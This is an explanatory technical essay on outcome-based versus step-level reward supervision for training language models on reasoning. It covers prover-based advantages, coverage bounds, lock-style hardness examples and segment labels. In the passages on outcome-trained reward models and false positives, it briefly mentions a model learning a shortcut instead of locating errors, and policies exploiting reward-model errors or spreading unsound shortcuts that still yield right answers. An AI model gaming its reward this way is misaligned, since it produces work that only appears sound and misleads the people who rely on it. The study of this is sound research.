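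Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested this difference in training. Models had to identify a hidden target by choosing which tools to consult before answering, with a penalty for consulting them. The task was small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like that policy, while models rewarded for the immediate progress of each step behaved most like a one-step lookahead rule. Models whose step rewards came from potential-based shaping stayed close to the best policy, even though the researchers had deliberately distorted the individual rewards.

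They also varied how much later progress counted towards the current step, from none to all. The trained models switched from the short-sighted rule to the best policy somewhere between 50% and 70%. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards.

### Rewarding progress under a separate prover

If summed advantages only reproduce the outcome reward minus a constant, they can help only by making learning faster. Setlur and colleagues designed their method with this in mind. They call the policy they want to improve the base policy, π, and compute advantages under a different policy, the prover μ. In their update, each step receives the score

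Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

where α sets the weight of the prover's opinion. Using the base policy as its own prover would add nothing, since its advantages already drive ordinary training on outcomes.

A prover is no help if it nearly always fails, because its chance of success is close to zero before and after every step, or if it nearly always succeeds, because it recovers even from bad steps. The researchers mostly used a best-of-K prover, which samples K solutions from the base policy and keeps the best. If the base policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, the advantage is 0.2 under the base policy, 0.42 under a best-of-4 prover, and only 0.03 under a best-of-32 prover. In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter base model, K = 4 worked best, ahead of 2 and 32.

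The prover need not be stronger than the base policy. For a base model with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter model worked better as the prover than the base model itself. The paper's improvement theorem explains why. The guaranteed gain from one update is larger when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the base policy's possible steps, and smaller when the two policies disagree too much about which steps are good.

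Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict these advantages and tested them with Google's Gemma models on MATH. When the combined score guided a search that repeatedly extended the most promising partial solutions, accuracy was more than 8% higher than when an ORM chose among finished solutions with the same computing budget. Part of this gain comes from searching step by step, since using the new scores only to rank finished solutions improved accuracy by about 4%. In reinforcement learning, the combined score gave over 7% higher accuracy than an ORM and matched the ORM's accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. Earlier automatically trained PRMs had added only 1–2% in reinforcement learning.

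Theorem 6 does not fully explain this success. It applies to policies that maximise the sum of advantages, whereas the update above credits each step with only its own advantage. In the two-step problem, take a base policy that already acts well in b and c, and set α to 1. Going to c scores 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 and going to b scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the update favours the worse path. The prover disagrees with the base policy about the first step, which is the kind of conflict the researchers warn about in their own theorem. Their method gains speed by giving up the general guarantee, so the choice of prover matters more than "any policy" suggests.

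### What the continuations cost

If the prover never succeeds, every advantage is zero except at the last step, where it equals the outcome. The best policy is unchanged, but the learner receives only ordinary outcome supervision. Setlur and colleagues saw both extremes in a toy task where a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols. Only provers within a limited range of strength helped. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy within 350 training rounds, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective.

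Estimates of the advantage are also noisy. If a prover succeeds once in a thousand attempts, eight continuations will all fail 99% of the time, giving an estimated value of zero. Even when the success rate is near one half, a value estimated from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25, which is more than most single steps change the chance of success. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 200 continuations from the point before the step and 200 from the point after it. Training a model on many noisy estimates averages out some of the noise. Setlur and colleagues found that it is better to sample more solutions when the budget is small, and to run more continuations from each point when it is large.

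### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gets step scores from outcome labels without using continuations. Its reward model writes out its reasoning before judging the steps, and is rewarded only for its verdict on the whole solution. The step scores are meant to measure whether a step is correct, not how likely it is to lead to a correct answer.

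The main test was ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5, and one of the same size trained with Math-Shepherd's method scored 28.9. These models differ in more than their labels, so supervision alone may not account for the gaps. A sister model, whose score had risen from 63.8 to 77.7, allowed a better control. The same starting model scored 62.8 when trained to solve problems instead, so practice at mathematics does not explain the gain.

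The paper supports the method with a bound from information theory. The model's written reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct if three conditions hold: the outcome is hard to judge at a glance, the model eventually judges it accurately, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. But an outcome label is a single yes or no, so the bound guarantees at most one bit, which is too little to locate the first error in a long solution. The evidence that the step verdicts are accurate therefore comes from the experiments. Two human annotators checked 60 solutions and found that the sister model had identified the first error in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38.

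Training improved the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving verdicts, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them without reasoning first. One older model quickly learned to judge outcomes, but its step verdicts improved at first and then got worse. The researchers think it had found a shortcut for predicting that a solution was wrong without locating the mistake.

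Gains were also smaller when the model judged the work of AI agents that search the web or use software tools. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 41.5% to 46.0% on average but lost 3.2 points on one of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent often fails because it gathered too little evidence or left out a necessary action. In those cases, there may be no clearly wrong step for a verdict on the outcome to reveal.

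## Where the equivalence fails, and whether it covers language models

Theorem 1 compares two offline learners. It assumes that rewards add up across steps, the reward class contains the true reward, states are Markov, coverage is good, and outcome labels are right on average. Nearly all of these assumptions are questionable when a language model writes out a solution.

### Coverage when the state is the whole text

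Because a language model's next step can depend on anything it has written, the safe way to make the states Markov is to let each state be all the text so far. But the last state and action then contain the entire trajectory, so their probability is the probability of that trajectory. C_sa can never exceed C_traj, and in this case the two are equal.

In the earlier task with 20 left-or-right choices, the target policy always goes left and C_sa is 2. Suppose the state at each step is instead the list of earlier choices. The target policy always reaches the state "left every time so far" and goes left again. The random behaviour policy does both with probability 1/2 at step 1, 1/4 at step 2 and 1/2^20 at step 20, so C_sa rises from 2 to 1,048,576, even though the task and the data are the same.

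In their section on DPO, Jia and colleagues concede that when a language model appends tokens to a text, state-action coverage "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability". They expect their DPO bound to be more useful in fields such as robotics, where the state can be compact. The same limit applies to Theorem 1, even though they present language models as the paper's motivation.

Outcome labels can still be sufficient without the guarantee. In the 20-step task, 21 numbers still determine every total if the learner knows that each reward depends only on the current step and choice. C_sa does not depend on this knowledge. Ren and Xie note that theorists can instead measure coverage against only the functions in the relevant class, and in this example that measure would stay at 21. A large C_sa also weakens the guarantees for step labels, since a learner with step rewards needs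 at least C_sa/ε² trajectories in the worst case. For full-text states, therefore, both bounds in the theorem are too large to be useful.

A more compact state might restore the guarantee. Once a model has reached x − 6 = 5, the rest of the solution depends on that equation and hardly on the wording that led to it. But the state must also contain whatever the reward depends on. If a solution succeeds only when every line is sound, the state must record whether any earlier line was false.

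### A combination lock

An all-success outcome is a product of step rewards, each 0 or 1. Ren and Xie prove that outcome labels can be exponentially expensive in this case, using a problem that works like a combination lock. There is one state per step and there are two actions, one of which is correct. The correct actions form a hidden code of H binary digits. The behaviour policy chooses at random, and a trajectory is labelled 1 if it matches the whole code and 0 otherwise. C_sa is 2 and C_traj is 2^H. For any offline learner with n trajectories, there is a code for which

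expected loss ≥ 1/4 × (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

With 20 steps, no learner can guarantee an expected loss below 1/8 from fewer than 2^18 (262,144) trajectories. The best possible return is 1.

The proof compares two codes. They produce different data only if some trajectory matches one of them, which happens with probability 2/2^20 per trajectory. Otherwise every label is 0 under both codes, and the learner cannot tell them apart. A wrong guess lowers the success rate substantially, because a policy that favours the wrong action at even one step opens the lock at most half the time.

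This bound understates how many trajectories the learner needs. With 262,144 random trajectories, there is a 78% chance that none matches the code and the learner must guess among hundreds of thousands of possibilities. A direct calculation shows that reducing the expected loss to 1/8 takes about 2.2 million trajectories.

If every step has a label, the learner can work out the code from a single trajectory by keeping the correct choices and reversing the others. This requires labels after the first mistake, but in the OpenAI experiment the labellers mostly stopped there. The learner can then work out the code only up to the first mistake in each trajectory, so to learn the last digit it needs a trajectory whose first 19 choices are all correct. Only one in 524,288 random trajectories is like this. With a fixed random dataset, these labels are therefore hardly better than outcome labels.

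The same labels are far more useful online, because the learner can reuse the digits it already has. Each new attempt reveals at least one more digit, so 20 attempts are enough. An online learner with only outcome labels has to try whole codes one by one and needs about half a million attempts on average.

The lock does not contradict Theorem 1, because the lock's outcome is not a sum of step rewards. It becomes one if we add "no error so far" to the state and give a reward of 1 at the last step when the whole code is right. The theorem then applies, but the best policy always reaches step 20 without an error and chooses correctly there, while the random policy does so with probability 1/2^20. This makes C_sa equal to 2^20, so the bound is useless.

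A final-answer check raises the same problem. If the state is the full text, the check can be written as a sum of step rewards, all zero except the last, but then C_sa equals C_traj. A compact state can keep C_sa small, but the outcome may no longer be a sum of step rewards. For example, Lightman and colleagues scored whole solutions by multiplying the scores of their steps.

Sums and products can reward very different behaviour. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. Attempts average 99 correct steps, but only 37% of them get every step right. A policy trained to maximise the number of correct steps can therefore score almost full marks while most of its solutions contain an error.

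Some products are easier than the lock. When two coefficients stay small, Ren and Xie prove a polynomial bound for a class of outcomes that includes products. One coefficient, κ, compares how much two candidate reward functions differ step by step with how much their outcomes differ on the data. In the 20-step lock, two codes that differ in every digit give different rewards at all 20 steps, but their outcomes differ on only 2 trajectories in 2^20, so κ is about 10 million. The other coefficient measures how much of the difference in step rewards remains when the learner computes a step's value from the value of what follows.

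### A pretrained model does not guess at random

The lock is a worst case, and its difficulty depends heavily on the behaviour policy. If the policy picks the right action with probability 0.8 at each step instead of 0.5, it opens a 20-step lock 1.2% of the time. With probability 0.95, it succeeds 36% of the time, and a few dozen attempts will almost certainly include a success. In the lock, C_traj is one divided by the success rate, so it falls from about a million at probability 0.5 to 87 at 0.8 and 2.8 at 0.95.

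Something similar holds for language models. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and the target policy reproduces only the model's successful attempts, in their original proportions. Each of those attempts is 1/p times as likely under the target policy as under the model, so C_traj is 1/p. If the model solves the problem 5% of the time, C_traj is 20. Because C_traj is this small, it matters little that C_sa has grown to equal it. This helps to explain how DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems at the start of training, could learn from outcomes alone.

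The argument is weaker for hard problems and long solutions. If a model never solves a problem, outcome labels give it no signal to learn from, as happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 100 steps without error in only 0.6% of attempts, and 200 steps in 0.0035%. Real success rates may fall more slowly, because some wrong steps are recoverable.

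### Learning while collecting data

An online learner can choose what to try next, so the coverage of a fixed dataset does not limit it. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) replace C_sa with coverability, C_cov, which is the coverage ratio of the worst-covered policy under the best possible data distribution for each step. C_cov therefore depends on the environment and the set of policies, not on any particular dataset. In the 20-step task with one state per step, it is 2.

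Their algorithm finds a good policy in about C_cov · H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a term for the size of the function classes, when total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is roughly H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. The result requires function classes that contain the true rewards, the true values, and the value functions produced by one-step updates. For text, it has the same weakness as Theorem 1, because C_cov is 2^20 if the state is the list of all 20 choices and the policies include every possible sequence.

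The algorithm chooses a reward model and a value function together, favouring pairs that predict a high return and still fit the observed totals. Fitting the reward model first, as the offline procedure does, can fail. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step problem in which the first step always gives a reward of 0.20. At the second step, action 1 gives 0.20 and action 2 gives 0.19. A false reward model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to action 1 and 0.39 to action 2. The true and false models both give a total of 0.39 when the learner takes action 2, so data from that action cannot distinguish them. A learner that settles on the false model always chooses action 2 and gets 0.01 less than the best possible total in every episode, however long it trains.

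They also construct a problem in which step rewards help exponentially, even though the outcome is a sum and there are only two steps. The learner must find a hidden direction v in d dimensions. At the first step it picks a direction a from a large set that includes v, and this choice determines both rewards. Write x for the inner product of a and v, which measures how closely they align. The rewards are

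first step: (1 + x + bonus) / 3

second step: (1 − x) / 3

The bonus is positive only if a is exactly v. The second reward shows how close each guess came to v, and an algorithm can use it to find v in about d²/ε² episodes. In the total reward, x cancels, so every wrong guess has an expected total of 2/3. An outcome learner can therefore only try one direction after another, and the number of directions is exponential in d. With d = 100, the construction allows more than 600 million directions. Without noise, step rewards for 100 suitably chosen directions would be enough to determine v.

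The positive result still holds here because C_cov is at least the number of directions, which makes the result's bound exponential too. The learner with step rewards does better by exploiting the linear form of the second reward, which summing the rewards hides. Jia and colleagues therefore prove near-equivalence for problems that are easy because the data cover them well, but not for problems that are easy because the rewards have a simple form.

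### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measure sound reasoning, false positives violate this assumption, because the final-answer check gives full marks to a flawed solution.

Random labelling errors would be a smaller problem than false positives. If a checker flips each label with probability 0.1, regardless of the attempt, better policies still receive better labels on average, and the learner only needs more data. False positives are systematic because the same flawed solution gets the same wrong label every time, so collecting more labels does not correct the error.

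The harm depends on the aim. If only the answer matters, the label is accurate and no premise fails. If the aim is a correct answer by sound reasoning, a policy within ε of the best at producing correct answers can fall short of the best by up to ε plus the rate at which it reaches right answers by unsound steps. That rate may be low in the training data and much higher after training. A shortcut that appears in one attempt in a thousand can spread to every attempt if it always produces the right answer, because the outcome reward doesn't penalize it. The DeepMind team's trace-error figures suggest that right answers reached by unsound steps are not rare.

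Step labels must be accurate too, since a policy can exploit a PRM's systematic errors in the same way.

### Labels on segments

A developer can also label every few steps. In the 20-step lock, suppose a checker marks each block of five steps as right or wrong. A random attempt gets a given block right with probability 1/32, so 200 attempts are enough to find the correct steps in all four blocks with over 99% probability. With only one label per attempt, the same confidence would require millions of attempts. For a lock with H steps, the number of attempts stays polynomial in H if each block has about log H steps, which means about H/log H labels per attempt.

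Emadi arrives at the same H/log H scaling from a model of fading signals. Each step partly blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier state, leaving at most a fraction η of the statistical signal. The number of samples needed by a test that uses only outcomes therefore grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end. With a million outcomes and one set of assumptions about the initial signal, such a test can detect the difference up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only 32 if it is 0.7. If every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are the best choice for the worst case.

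These figures do not directly apply to the learners in Theorem 1. Those learners see the intermediate steps as well as the outcome, so they may be able to learn the value of late states first and work backwards, which the bound does not rule out. An early step with almost no effect on the outcome may also not need judging, but in the lock example it does. A correct first digit raises a random guesser's chance of success only from 1/2^20 to 1/2^19, yet no policy can open the lock without it.

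The benefit of segment labels also depends on what they measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each attempt into m equal segments and studies online learning where the rewards are linear in known features and the aim is to maximise their sum. If each label is the segment's total reward plus noise, more segments barely improve the worst-case guarantee, and a nearly matching lower bound confirms this. Particular problems can differ. In the chain from the H⁴ lower bound, for example, separate step rewards save a factor of H.

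With yes-or-no labels, the number of segments matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues assume that the chance of a "yes" follows a logistic curve in the segment's total reward. The learner's accumulated loss then contains the factor

exp( H · r_max / (2m) )

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. For H = 20 and r_max = 1, this is about 22,000 with one segment, 12 with four and 1.6 with twenty. The curve is nearly flat for large totals, so long segments produce uninformative labels. A segment with a total of 5 gets a "yes" 99.3% of the time and one with a total of 4 gets it 98.2% of the time, while totals of 20 and 19 are practically indistinguishable. This label is not an all-success label, but both lose information when they compress a long segment into one bit.

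### Whether the experiment and the theorem conflict

| | OpenAI experiment, 2023 | Theorem 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learns | a grader for finished solutions | a policy, by way of fitted step rewards |
| Outcome label | right answer, or every step accepted | sum of the true step rewards |
| State | the full text | any Markov state with good coverage |
| Measure of success | problems solved by the grader's choice | data needed to come within ε of the best policy |
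| Scope | particular models and amounts of data | every problem that meets the premises |

The two results are compatible. The theorem allows outcome labels to require polynomially more data, and the later bounds put the worst-case difference at up to a factor of H. With a fixed amount of data, that difference could easily produce a gap like the one Lightman and colleagues measured. Their experiment did not test how the gap grows with solution length, which is what the theorem bounds.

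Coverage, which the theorem is mainly about, was also a minor issue in the experiment. The ORM learned from random solutions by the same generator whose solutions it later ranked. Picking the best of N solutions makes any given solution at most N times as likely as before, so C_traj was at most 1,860 however long the solutions were. The grader's main difficulty was learning from limited data which solutions were sound, and knowing the location of the first mistake made this easier.

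The conflict is over interpretation. The theorem does not establish that the gap in the OpenAI experiment probably comes from the algorithms, which is how Jia and colleagues explain any observed gap. The gap could also reflect the polynomial increase in data that the theorem permits, false positives among the outcome labels, or an outcome that requires every step to succeed, which the theorem does not cover with a compact state. The experiment also gives no reason to think that outcome labels must fail for training policies. A direct test would train policies on each kind of label for the same solutions and measure how the amount of data needed changes as the solutions get longer.
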